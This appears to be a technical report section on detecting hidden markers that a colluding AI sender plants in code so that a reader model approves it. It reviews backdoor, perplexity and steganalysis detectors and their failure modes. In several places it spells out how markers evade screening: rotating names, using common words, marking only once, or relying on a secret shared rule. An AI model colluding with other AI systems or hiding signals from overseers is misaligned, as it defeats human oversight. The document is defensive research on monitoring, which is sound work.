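Another repair measures how much the text's perplexity falls when a word is removed. Qi, Chen and colleagues developed this method in *ONION* (2020) to protect text classifiers from *backdoors*. A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally until a planted word, the trigger, appears in its input, and then gives the answer an attacker chose. A trigger resembles a marker because both change a reader's verdict regardless of the rest of the text.

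ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text. It then deletes the words one at a time and computes the perplexity pᵢ of the text without word i. The suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A large positive score means the text becomes much more predictable without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

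An invented text of ten tokens contains one odd token with a surprisal of 14 bits. It raises the next token's surprisal from 2 bits to 6. The other eight have 2 bits each. The total is 36 bits, the average 3.6, and the perplexity about 12.1. If the screener deletes the odd token, the next one returns to 2 bits, and the remaining nine average 2 bits, for a perplexity of 4. The odd token's score is the drop in perplexity, about 8.1. Deleting one of the eight 2-bit tokens removes only 2 bits, which raises the average of the rest, so that token scores about −1.6.

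The example shows an advantage of the deletion score over the maximum, which would count only the odd token's own 14 bits and not its effect on later tokens. But perplexity is an average, so deleting the 14-bit marker from the 400-token file lowers it only from 4.08 to 4.00, a score of about 0.08. The marker may still rank first within the file, but a threshold that works for sentences is far too high for files. Scoring a 400-word file also takes 401 runs of the model instead of one.

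The screener can judge a whole text by the largest suspicion score in it. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used ONION in much this way, taking a large change in perplexity as a sign that a text contained a trigger. The scoring model was a version of GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters.

Qi and colleagues examined the method in detail on single sentences from film reviews. It removed the planted word from 690 of 912 marked sentences, or 75.7%. It also removed at least one word from 524 of 1,821 unmarked sentences, which would be a false-positive rate of 28.8% if the method were used as a screener. If 10 of 100,000 outputs were marked, these rates would give about 28,800 false flags and seven or eight true ones.

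In their published examples, planted and innocent words sometimes have nearly equal scores. The meaningless planted word "mb" scored 86.88 in one sentence, while the innocent "soccer" scored 86.90 in another. The innocent word "Jagger" scored 85.85 in a sentence about the singer's acting. Other planted words scored much higher, up to 211.49.

False alarms matter less for ONION's own purpose, because a classifier can usually still label a review correctly when a harmless word is removed. Across its experiments, ONION lowered accuracy on clean text by about one percentage point. False alarms are a bigger problem for an overseer who sends every flag to a person, because that person has to check each one.

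The method did much worse on code, where it was less accurate than random flagging. Sun and colleagues compared it with their own detector, using a code model of seven billion parameters and a threshold of zero. Across four kinds of programming task, it flagged an average of 63% to 80% of the clean snippets but only 25% to 43% of those with a planted feature.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The planted feature was a complete, grammatical statement, and every token in it scored below zero, whereas the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` scored above zero. Deleting one token from a well-formed statement leaves a broken statement, which is harder to predict. For example, deleting the name `heron` from `heron = 0` leaves `= 0`, which is not valid code. A screener for code should therefore replace names with common ones instead of deleting them, and delete statements only as a whole.

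Whole planted phrases are similarly hard to detect in ordinary language. In the film review tests on one classifier, ONION reduced the attack success rate by about 60 percentage points when the planted text was rare words, but by only 24 when it was a sentence. Each word of the sentence fits the words around it, so removing one at a time often doesn't make the text more fluent.

### Dividing by the expected surprisal

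A surprisal of 10 bits can be normal at one point in a program and unusual at another. A new variable could have any of thousands of names, so most names have a high surprisal. After a complete line of code, a new line almost always follows, so anything else is unusual. Raw surprisal doesn't account for this difference, so a normalised score divides the actual surprisal by the surprisal the model expected at that point.

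To get the expected surprisal, the screener multiplies each possible next token's surprisal by its probability and adds up the results. If one token has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, the expected surprisal is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, used this idea to tell machine-written text from human writing. High perplexity doesn't reliably indicate a human author, even though language models usually write text with low perplexity. If somebody asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer has high perplexity when measured without the request. They call this the capybara problem and built their detector, Binoculars, to address it.

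Binoculars uses two closely related models. For a text of L tokens, its score is

B = [−Σ log q(xᵢ) / L] / [−Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v) / L].

The numerator is the average surprisal of the actual tokens xᵢ under one model, whose probabilities are q. The denominator is an average of expected surprisals. At each position i, it weights the same model's surprisal for every possible token v by the other model's probability pᵢ(v). An unusual subject raises both, so much of its effect cancels out. The capybara text had a high perplexity but a Binoculars score of only 0.73, well below the 0.901 threshold under which the detector classes a text as machine-written.

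Binoculars detected over 90% of the text from ChatGPT and other models on several kinds of document, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It remains in use, for example as one of the detectors in *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written posts about disasters.

These figures do not apply to markers. Binoculars detects machine-written text, and everything the web shop's sender writes is machine-written. Hans and colleagues did not test source code or texts whose authors were trying to avoid detection. The score is also a ratio of two averages, which dilutes a single marker as before. If the 400-token file has an expected average of 2 bits per token, the 14-bit marker raises the ratio only from 1.00 to 1.015.

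The normalisation is more useful if the screener applies it to each token and then takes the maximum. Suppose the expected surprisal is 8 bits where the sender names a variable, and the name `heron` has a surprisal of 10 bits. The ratio is 1.25, which is unremarkable. Between two paragraphs of a report, the model is nearly certain that one blank line will follow, so the expected surprisal is only 0.2 bits. A second blank line with a surprisal of 6 bits has a ratio of 30. The normalised score therefore ranks the formatting marker above the variable name, even though the name has the higher raw surprisal.

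When the screener works token by token, it must compare the actual and expected surprisal at the same position. *CrisisFake* notes that its code averages the ratio's numerator and denominator over slightly different sets of positions. This mismatch has little effect on a long text, but it would make a single token's score meaningless.

Ratios can also exaggerate. By the model's estimate, a token with a surprisal of 6 bits turns up one time in 64, so a file with 200 nearly certain positions might contain about three such tokens by chance, each with a very high ratio. Another option is to add up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the actual one. If thousands of rare names together have a 30% chance of appearing, a name as rare as `heron` is quite normal there. If the second blank line and all rarer tokens add up to 2%, the blank line is more unusual, even though it is much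 more probable than `heron`.

Detectors of machine text also use simpler measures. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of expert-edited machine text, describes one based on a token's rank when all possible tokens are sorted from most to least likely. A marker screener that used rank would miss the second blank line, which might well be the second most likely continuation.

Hans and colleagues' detector has to work without the prompt, but the overseer gave the sender its task and can include the same instructions in the scoring model's input. This deals with part of the capybara problem directly, so normalisation only has to handle what the instructions don't specify.

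### Rare names, likely words and repeated markers

Even with these repairs, surprisal measures only how unusual something is, and innocent writers use unusual words. Most of the words that ONION wrongly removed from film reviews were rare. The wrongly removed words had an average frequency rank of 637,106 in GPT-2's training text, where rank 1 is the most common word, compared with 148,340 for the dataset as a whole. Code is also full of unusual but innocent terms, such as product names, company-specific abbreviations, and the names of little-known libraries. The web shop's overseer could reduce these false alarms by giving the model other files from the same project, where many of the names already occur.

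Summing a feature's scores over many files also helps separate a recurring marker from accidental oddities. Sun and colleagues show a snippet in which the ordinary token `hex` had a higher suspicion score than the planted `rb`, but `rb` had a far higher total across all the snippets.

Screening makes the opposite error, missing the marker, when the marker consists of likely words. If the sender signals by using `sum`, which appears in 20% of unmarked submissions, the word's surprisal is about 2.3 bits. That is close to the file's average, so no choice of window or threshold can make it stand out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty detecting triggers that fit their context, replace one word with another, or consist of a sentence structure.

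Common features work poorly as signals, which is somewhat reassuring. Sun and colleagues tried the word `get`, which occurs in 61.48% of the Python snippets in one dataset. It kept perplexity low but influenced the model much less than the rare `rb`, because the model had learned to connect `get` with many other things. This matches the trade-off for fixed markers, but a secret rule shared by the sender and the reader would still avoid that trade-off.

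Repetition can hide a marker that was conspicuous at first. Once a name has appeared in the file, it becomes a likely candidate wherever the program uses that variable again. Suppose `heron` has a surprisal of 10 bits at its first use and 1 bit at each of four later uses. The average over the five uses is 2.8 bits, which looks ordinary. The maximum is still 10 bits, as long as the screener includes the first use. If it reads a long file in separate pieces, it should note where each name first appears.

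Deleting one use at a time fails here. If the screener removes the first `heron`, the second becomes the first and its surprisal rises to about 10 bits. The total falls by about 1 bit instead of 10, so ONION gives the name a very low suspicion score. Renaming the variable throughout the file avoids this because it removes every use at once. The screener can then compare the total surprisal of the two versions, a difference that doesn't shrink as the file gets longer.

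Markers can also become predictable to a model through training. Rubel and colleagues tested this by scoring files with a model trained on both clean and altered files. All the altered files shared a fixed phrase, which the model tended to memorise, so here the researchers treated low perplexity as suspicious. This score worked much better than the clean model's when many altered files were near-copies of each other. On a version of one dataset with almost no near-copies, flagging 2% of the files caught only 1% of the altered ones, and catching 80% required flagging about 72% of the data. The researchers concluded that the score had mainly been finding the copies.

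Training the scoring model on the sender's past outputs should make innocent habits less surprising and so reduce false alarms. But if those outputs contain a recurring marker, the model will learn to predict that too. The overseer can compare the model with and without this training and look closely at features whose surprisal drops sharply. Many of them will be harmless habits, but any marker the trained model has learned to predict will be among them.

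## Unusual names, formatting and phrasing across many outputs

A score for one output often can't distinguish a marker from the odd names and phrases in innocent work. An overseer who has hundreds of outputs from the same sender can also check which oddities recur. If the intended reader approves whatever contains `heron`, the sender has to include `heron` in every output it is trying to get approved. Most innocent oddities, such as a supplier's strange name or an unusual abbreviation, appear in only one submission.

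*Pooled detection* counts features over many outputs and looks for those that appear too often. It depends on the marker being reused. A sender that needs only one bad submission approved can use its marker once, so counting won't reveal it.

### From outputs to a short list

The screener lists each output's features, such as the words in its variable names, and then counts how many outputs contain each feature. It should count outputs rather than uses, because a model may choose a variable name once and then repeat it fifty times in the same program.

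In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used such counts to measure how much ChatGPT had changed scientific writing. They recorded which of 2.4 million words appeared in each of 14.4 million biomedical abstracts.

The screener then compares the counts with the reference distribution. For their reference, Kobak and colleagues predicted each word's frequency in 2024 by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as predicted. Ratios are less informative for common words, so they also looked at differences. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted. An overseer could use the sender's earlier outputs in the same way, if confident that they predate the collusion.

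The next step is to correct for the number of features searched, as in the search of a single output. The simplest correction multiplies each feature's probability by that number. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), a study of whether AI models can recognise their own code, used a refinement called the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest of m probabilities by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. With a million features and only a few markers, the two corrections are almost identical.

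Finally, somebody has to inspect what remains. When Kobak and colleagues ran their comparison on earlier years, "ebola" stood out in 2015 at 9.9 times its predicted frequency, and "zika" in 2017 at 40.4 times, a larger ratio than for "delves". Disease outbreaks caused both increases. They sorted all 829 words that stood out between 2013 and 2024 by hand. The words from the Covid pandemic were almost all about its subject matter, while those from 2024 were almost all style words, such as "intricate".

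In the web shop, `heron` might become common because the shop has started selling a brand with that name. A person who knows this can dismiss the flag in seconds. If the tasks don't explain the name, the overseer can check whether the reader's verdicts depend on it.

### Features for each kind of marker

A screener can extract many of the useful features with fixed rules and no language model:

| Kind of marker | Features to count | What the screener needs |
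|---|---|---|
| Naming | Words within names; share of names in each case style | Fixed rules |
| Formatting | Blank lines, tabs, trailing spaces, comment layout, punctuation, invisible characters | Fixed rules |
| Phrasing | Sequences of words; sentence openings | Fixed rules |
| Phrasing | Sequences of word classes; different wordings of one idea | A small model |

Programmers often join several words into one name, as in `heronTotal` (camel case) or `heron_total` (snake case). *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of planted patterns in code datasets, splits names at these joins. Both examples then count towards `heron`, which a search for whole names would miss. The case style is also a feature, because switching styles could itself be a signal.

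*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), on identifying the model behind a program, lists layout features such as the ratio of tabs to spaces, the placement of braces, spaces at the ends of lines, and the amount of commenting. A person reading the code would not see invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, but a program can find every one by comparing each character with a list of permitted ones. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian text and certain emoji, but source code for an English-language shop should contain hardly any.

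Such simple rules can be very effective. Barkhordar and Thapa compared short programs that OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote for the same tasks. Picking the longer program in each pair identified GPT-5's in 97.5% of cases. When GPT-5 was asked which program was its own, it was right in 81.9%.

Phrasing is harder to capture. Counting sequences of two or three words would find a repeated "weather permitting", and counting the first words of sentences would find an unusual opening. A fixed rule would treat "if the weather holds" as a different phrase from "weather permitting", but a small model could group the two by meaning. It could also label each word's part of speech so that the screener can count recurring sentence structures.

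### One name in 12 submissions

Suppose the screener looks at a batch of 512 submissions, and `heron` normally appears in one of every 1,024 clean submissions. If they were all clean, the expected number with the name would be 0.5, but it appears in 12.

If submissions acquire the name independently, the number that contain it approximately follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes counts of rare events. With an expected count of λ, the probability of exactly k is

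P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!.

Summing this formula over k ≥ 12, with λ = 0.5, gives a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. After correction for a million features, it is about 3 in 10 million. A single appearance of a name this rare carries 10 bits of surprise. The 12 appearances together carry about 41.5 bits, well above the 26.6 needed when searching a million features.

The evidence weakens quickly as the count falls:

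| Submissions with the name | Chance of at least this many | After correction for a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | No evidence |
| 5 | 1 in 5,800 | No evidence |
| 8 | 1 in 16 million | 6% |
| 9 | 1 in 290 million | 0.3% |
| 12 | 3 in 10 trillion | 3 in 10 million |

If a million features each had an expected count of 0.5, about 90,000 of them would appear at least twice by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the screener should flag only features that appear at least nine times.

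Changing the marker each time has a similar effect. If the sender uses 12 different names, each with an expected count of 0.5, each name appears only once, and any given name has a 39% chance of appearing at least once innocently. The screener might recover some of the evidence by counting groups of names. Suppose all 12 are bird names, and an innocent batch contains three submissions with bird names on average. The chance of at least 12 such submissions is about 7 in 100,000. That is good evidence if the screener searched 100 groups (0.7% after correction), but it is no evidence if the screener searched a million.

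Kobak and colleagues measured a larger effect by grouping words. The share of abstracts containing any of 222 rarer style words was 11.1 percentage points higher than predicted, compared with 4.5 points for "potential" alone. They could choose the group because each word already stood out by itself. Names that the sender uses only once don't stand out this way, so the overseer has to guess what they have in common. If the sender and reader share a secret rule about ordinary names, the names may have nothing visible in common.

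The Poisson calculation also depends on a good estimate of the expected count. Suppose the overseer has only 512 clean submissions, and none contains `heron`. If the name were equally common in the clean and suspect batches, the chance that all 12 appearances would fall in the suspect batch is 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096. That is far too likely to count as evidence after a search over a million features. With 2,048 clean submissions and still no `heron`, the chance falls to 1 in 5¹², or about 0.4% after correcting for the million features. In this case, the clean batch therefore has to be at least four times the size of the suspect batch.

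Unusual names also recur for innocent reasons. If all 12 submissions extend the same program for recording bird sightings, the sender probably chose the name once and kept using it. The overseer can count projects instead of submissions, so these 12 would count as one.

### KillBadCode

KillBadCode, a detector by Sun and colleagues, combines pooling with surprisal to find *poisoned* code snippets in training data. These contain a trigger that an attacker added so that a model trained on them learns a backdoor. ONION, which deletes one word at a time, had failed on such code. KillBadCode keeps the deletion step but uses the scores differently.

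The detector starts with a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it. Sun and colleagues trained this model on clean code, and found that results stopped improving at about 2,000 snippets. For every snippet s in the suspect dataset, the detector computes the average surprisal H(s), then deletes one token at a time and computes the average again. It records a drop when the deletion makes the code more predictable and ignores the token otherwise. It then adds up the drops for identical tokens across all snippets:

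S(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without t)),

where the sum runs over every occurrence of token t in the dataset. The ten tokens with the highest totals become the suspects, and the detector flags every snippet that contains any of them.

The researchers tested KillBadCode on four datasets, ranging from about 22,000 to 252,000 training snippets in C, Java and Python. They altered 1% of the snippets in five ways, which made 20 tests. KillBadCode caught every altered snippet in all 20. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0.53% to 23.43% and was usually highest when the alteration renamed variables. The abstract reports an average of 8.30%, but the 20 rates average about 6.8%. KillBadCode took between 5 and 43 minutes per dataset, while ONION took between 17 and 43 hours.

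Pooling works here because a planted token has a moderate effect in many snippets. Suppose deleting the innocent `hex` lowers the average surprisal by 0.3 bits in each of five snippets, while deleting the planted `rb` lowers it by 0.2 bits in each of 200. The totals are 1.5 for `hex` and 40 for `rb`. Common tokens such as brackets don't reach large totals, because code usually becomes less predictable without them.

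A weak screener may be enough for this particular job, since a more capable scoring model made the results worse. In one test, the 4-gram model wrongly flagged 3.81% of clean snippets. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with Code Llama, a language model for code with billions of parameters, the rate rose to 92.87%. CodeBERT, a smaller neural model, wrongly flagged 65.24% of clean snippets and caught only 59.87% of altered ones. Sun and colleagues think this happens because the neural models use the whole snippet to make predictions, so one strange token affects them little. The 4-gram model uses only three tokens of context, so a token absent from its training data makes its predictions much worse.

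How much the detector catches depends heavily on its tokenizer, the program that splits code into tokens. It caught everything with Code Llama's tokenizer, but an average of only 8.37% with CodeBERT's on the same dataset. CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts code into larger pieces, and the detector probably missed so much because the planted token was often hidden inside a longer one.

Two of the five alterations varied from snippet to snippet. One used a token chosen at random from five, and the other used a newly generated statement each time. KillBadCode still caught all five alterations. In the smallest dataset, 1% is about 220 snippets, so each of the five tokens would appear about 44 times, and a list of ten suspect tokens could include all five. The web shop's 12 marked submissions would be far harder to find if the sender rotated among five names, because each name would appear only two or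 three times.

The detector also returns ten suspect tokens even when nothing has been planted, so an overseer cannot use it to confirm that a batch is clean. If 1% of the shop's submissions were marked, a screener with KillBadCode's average rates would flag nearly seven unmarked submissions for every marked one. But a person could first inspect the ten tokens and dismiss the harmless ones, which takes much less work than reading every flagged submission.

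### How poisoned data differs from a colluding sender

Pooling is well suited to detecting poisoned data because an attacker who wants a model to learn a trigger has to repeat it in the training data. Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that planted patterns often have to appear in at least 0.1% of a dataset to work. But a colluding reader that has already learned the convention can respond to a marker the first time it appears.

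Clean examples are also easier to find for training data. Sun and colleagues could take them from well-known public datasets, and in one test the method still caught everything when the clean code came from a different source. The shop's overseer needs clean writing from the model he suspects. Triggers in training data often fit badly because a program usually inserts them into code that somebody else wrote, while the sender writes the marker and the surrounding code together and can make them fit. When Sun and colleagues chose triggers to suit their surroundings, the detector still caught about 95%, but those triggers had also been added to finished code.

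False positives also cause more trouble in oversight than in training. A developer can discard 7% of the training data with little harm, but an overseer who wrongly suspects 7% of submissions has to investigate them or delay useful work.

### Counting pairs of features

A marker might also be a combination of features that are each ordinary alone, such as a particular comment style and a particular way of writing a loop. Xiao and colleagues looked for such combinations in datasets where the planted patterns were mainly *watermarks*, which are pairs of features that appear together unusually often. A watermark lets the owner of a dataset prove that somebody has trained a model on it.

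For every pair of features, they counted the code samples containing both and flagged the pair if its count was more than three standard deviations above the average for each of the two features. They then removed pairs that also stood out in clean code, such as `numpy` and `np`, the name of a Python library and its usual abbreviation. The method found every watermarked sample in the main tests, but it also flagged about 37% of the clean samples and a similar share of samples in datasets with no watermark.

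Part of the reason is probably that the threshold doesn't account for how many pairs the method searches. Even if counts followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and counts of code features are much more uneven than that. Because 1,000 features already make about 500,000 pairs, correcting for the search requires a much stricter threshold, which makes real markers easier to miss. An overseer searching for pairs should therefore keep the list of features short.

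### Pooling by user

Pooling can work even when no single feature repeats. In *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015) tried to identify people who used CoverTweet, a program that hides a few bits in a tweet by rewording it. A secret key determines which wordings carry which bits, so there is no fixed word to look for. In one setting, CoverTweet hid a single bit per tweet, as much as a marker carries.

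The researchers measured 203 features of each tweet, including word lengths, the frequency of common words, and the probability of its word sequences under a language model. For each batch of tweets by the same user, they computed the maximum, minimum, mean and variance of every feature, which gave 812 numbers. Small changes that always go in the same direction shift the mean. Changes in different directions can show up in the variance, and an occasional extreme shows up in the maximum or minimum. The researchers trained a classifier on half of the users and tested it on the other half.

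They report results as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random marked item above a random unmarked one, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.551 for automatically reworded single tweets with one hidden bit, and 0.963 for batches of 100. Single tweets were bound to be difficult because CoverTweet left a tweet unchanged if it already carried the right bit, which should be true of about half of them. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.75.

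Pooling also helped when a person had chosen the most natural rewording. People could not tell these tweets from ordinary ones, even with four bits hidden in each, but the classifier's error rate on batches of 100 was 21%. Knowing the hiding method also reduced errors. In batches of ten with two hidden bits per tweet, the error rate was 21.7% with features based on CoverTweet's own list of rewordings and 31.1% with general features of word sequences. A screener that doesn't know the convention can use only the general features.

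The training examples also had to resemble the test examples. When the researchers trained the classifier on automatically reworded tweets and tested it on those a person had chosen, it was unreliable, and larger batches made it less accurate. A consistent difference between training and test data adds up over a batch, just as a consistent trace does.

Wilson and colleagues could compare many innocent Twitter users, but the web shop has only one sender. The shop's overseer can group outputs by date or task type, but if the sender marks the same share in every group, the groups will look alike. Mixing marked and unmarked outputs also weakens the trace, because if only one output in 100 carries a marker, the batch mean shifts by a hundredth as much as if all of them did.

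### Habits that recur innocently

Unlike other innocent oddities, a model's habits recur across many outputs. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) examined how recognisable traces arise during training without anybody planting them. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found that names such as `next_num` were characteristic of GPT's programs, and that DeepSeek's comments tended to be more descriptive than GPT's. An overseer comparing GPT's code with human code might therefore mistake `next_num` for a planted marker.

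In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how strong these habits are. From a single response, their classifier identified which of eight models had written it 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Accuracy was 68% after they cut the beginnings and ends of the responses and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters, so word choice was still informative. In their strictest test, another model also paraphrased the text. Accuracy was then 22% to 27% with 50 words and about 50% with the whole response, so evidence of a writer's habits accumulates within a text as well as across texts.

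Even a model closely related to the sender may therefore be a poor source for the reference distribution. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with the larger models they were *distilled* from, meaning that each smaller model learned from the larger one. The classifier told each pair apart with 75% to 99.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A trusted model distilled from the sender would still write differently enough to cause false alarms.

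Updates to the sender also make a reference out of date. The more strongly the researchers adapted two models to mathematics problems, the more easily the classifier could distinguish each adapted model from its original. After an update, the overseer should expect some features to become more common for innocent reasons and collect new clean outputs.

The eight-way classifier was right about 85% to 95% of the time on explanations, advice and creative writing, but only 36% on rewriting a given text and 39% on combining given sources. Narrow tasks give a model less room to show its habits, and probably less room to plant markers, so an overseer has some reason to divide work into narrow tasks where possible.

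A weak model can learn a reference of this kind. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight GPT-2 models, each on a different author's books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the other seven. A screener that trains its scoring model on the sender's clean outputs could also sum surprisals over a batch, much as KillBadCode does.

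### Outliers in embedding space

The methods so far require someone to decide which features to count. A screener can avoid this by using a neural network to turn each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The screener can then treat each list as a point in space and flag points far from the rest.

*Text-ADBench* (2025) and *TAD-Bench* (2025) are benchmarks for this approach. They cover problems such as spam and fake news, in which the whole text is unusual. Neither is close to the marker problem, because renaming one variable in a long file barely changes the file's embedding. *TAD-Bench* also cites an earlier comparison in which no single model performed best on every dataset.

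The tests on planted code are more relevant, and their results are mostly poor. Xiao and colleagues tried two methods that look for outliers in the internal numbers of a model trained on the suspect data. In code completion, the first method caught 6% of the watermarked samples and flagged 6% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. The second caught 36% and flagged about a third of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues tried both methods on poisoned code. In two of the 20 tests, the second method caught over 98% of the altered snippets, with a false-positive rate of about 30%. In the other 18, it caught under half.

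Results depend heavily on what the embedding represents. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, compared an ordinary embedding, which places texts by meaning, with one trained to place texts by the same author close together whatever their subject. The detectors built on each embedding had 100 examples of the suspect model's writing. The style embedding reached an AUROC of 0.97 at telling machine-written Reddit comments from human ones, while the meaning embedding reached 0.67. An embedding based on meaning is probably a poor choice for detecting markers, because a submission containing `heron` does the same job as one containing `total`.

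Rivera Soto and colleagues also studied machine text deliberately rewritten to resemble a particular person's style. Even the style-based detector could not tell a single such document from human writing, but the machine and human text became distinguishable as the number of documents grew.

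## Trained classifiers and prompted judges

Surprisal and counting flag anything unusual, whether or not it resembles a marker. An overseer can give the screener a more specific task by training a small model to separate marked from unmarked outputs, or by asking a trusted model whether an output contains anything suspicious. Training has given much better results in published tests, but it requires labelled examples, and the overseer has none of real markers.

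### Training on invented markers

The web shop's overseer can make his own examples. He starts with submissions he has reason to think are clean. For each one, he has a model write a second version that contains a marker of his choosing, such as an odd variable name. Pairing the examples this way prevents a classifier from relying on what the code is for. If the marked examples were mostly payment code and the unmarked ones mostly search page code, a classifier could score well just by recognising payment code.

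He then *fine-tunes* a small language model, which means continuing its training on the new examples until it labels most of them correctly. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, had their models answer in words a question such as whether the text above is steganographic. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) describes a small extra layer that turns the model's internal numbers directly into a probability for each label.

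The overseer needs a score, not just a yes or no, so that he can choose the false-positive rate himself. If the model answers in words, the probability it gives to "yes" can serve as the score. He sets the threshold on clean outputs held out from training, then measures the share of marked test outputs that score above it. Ghanem plans to report his detector's results this way, at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

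Most steganalysis papers report accuracy (the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly) or precision (the share of flagged texts that hide a message). Yan and colleagues point out that these measures suit test sets in which marked and unmarked texts are about equally common. On one such set, a detector by Bai and colleagues had a precision of 88%, with a true-positive rate of 91% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. If only 10 outputs in 100,000 contained a marker, its precision would be below 0.1% at the same true-positive and false-positive rates.

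A classifier that reads a long file all at once can miss a single odd name, as average surprisal can. A similar remedy is to classify each name with the lines around it, then compare the file's highest score with a threshold based on the highest score from each of a set of clean files.

### From neighbouring words to large language models

The first detectors of hidden messages in text relied on hand-picked features. One used 57 of them, including average word length and the share of spaces. *TS-CNN* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) replaced such lists with a convolutional network, a type of neural network that scans a text and learns which patterns of one, two or three neighbouring words help detect hidden messages.

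They tested it on short Chinese poems in classical forms, all written by one program. Their collection held 216,000 poems, 16,000 of them without a message. For each test, they trained the network on 3,500 poems with a message and 3,500 without, then tried it on 500 more of each. They report precision and recall (the true-positive rate) of nearly 100%. Accuracy stayed above 97.5% when the hiding rate was above 10%.

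These results are now mainly of historical interest. The same program wrote the training poems and the test poems, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar hiding method. The poems without a message were also unusual, because the program produced one fixed poem for each opening when there was no message to hide. The network may simply have learned to detect departures from those fixed poems. Ordinary writing is full of such departures, so a detector of this kind would raise many false alarms on it.

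The next improvement was to train a network on ordinary text before showing it any labelled examples. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* first trained a network to predict words and then fine-tuned it as a detector. This network learned faster and detected messages better than one that started from random weights. The paper recommends the method when ordinary texts outnumber texts with messages, as they do for the overseer.

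Detectors built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then came to dominate the field. The August 2026 survey by Yan and colleagues lists 60 neural detection methods published since 2019. Only five can use large language models, an approach the survey describes as underexplored.

Bai and colleagues ran one of the larger comparisons. They used three schemes to generate sentences with hidden messages for each of three kinds of text (film reviews, news and tweets). Each of the nine resulting test collections contained 10,000 of these sentences and 10,000 ordinary ones. Two of the schemes, arithmetic coding and ADG, leave only faint statistical traces, while the third, Huffman coding, leaves clearer ones.

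Seven older neural detectors all scored below 75% accuracy on arithmetic coding and ADG, where guessing gives 50%. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters, and it reached 78% to 89% on the same two schemes and up to 91% on Huffman coding. They froze the original weights and trained only about four million added ones, 0.06% of the total, so the training fitted on a single graphics card.

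The table compares four kinds of detector on film reviews with arithmetic coding. The false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Detector | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B without fine-tuning | 52.5% | 73.8% | about 69% |
| ChatGPT with 32 examples | 66.6% | 93.0% | about 60% |
| Best older neural detector | 74.4% | 68.4% | about 20% |
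| Llama-7B after fine-tuning | 89.4% | 91.3% | about 13% |

Without fine-tuning, the same model performed close to chance. All of these systems are now old. Llama-7B dates from 2023, and the messages were hidden in text by GPT-2, which is far weaker at generating text than any model whose code an overseer would need to check today. The standard test collections are older still. Yan and colleagues found that most of the 60 methods relied on film reviews from 2011, tweets from 2009 or news articles from 2017. None of these collections consists of source code.

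### Recognising the writer instead of the message

A more serious problem with these accuracy figures is that a detector could do well just by recognising machine writing, as in the perplexity tests. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, people wrote the ordinary sentences and GPT-2 wrote every sentence with a hidden message. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers usually build such tests by taking human sentences as the ordinary texts and having a language model continue the openings of those sentences to make the texts with hidden messages.

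One of Bai and colleagues' results suggests that their detector relied on style. They trained a general version on arithmetic coding and Huffman coding, then tested it on Discop, a scheme not in its training data. It caught 76% of the Discop texts at a false-positive rate of 5.3%. Yet Discop leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged, so its texts should be statistically identical to the model's ordinary writing. The detector was probably responding to something other than the hidden message, perhaps GPT-2's style or a side effect of the experiment, such as texts that stop abruptly.

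Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers to distinguish texts produced by a scheme of this kind from ordinary writing by the same model, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. The web shop's screener faces the same task. An overseer should therefore test a classifier only on the sender's own outputs, both marked and unmarked. If he uses human code as the unmarked half, the classifier will look much better than it is.

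Fine-tuned detectors don't always do well, even with the advantage of comparing human and machine text. In *STLC-KG*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English model with 6.2 billion parameters, on tweets, film reviews and news. They tried three fine-tuning methods and report *F1 scores*, which combine precision and recall into one number, of 68.6% to 78.8%. The lowest score is only slightly above the 66.7% that a detector would get by flagging every text in a balanced test set.

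The best F1 score on film reviews was 73.5%, even though the average sentence with a message contained about 85 hidden bits in 24 words, compared with a marker's single bit. Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama had scored 9 to 16 points higher on similar texts with the same two schemes, so the choice of model and training details also matter a good deal.

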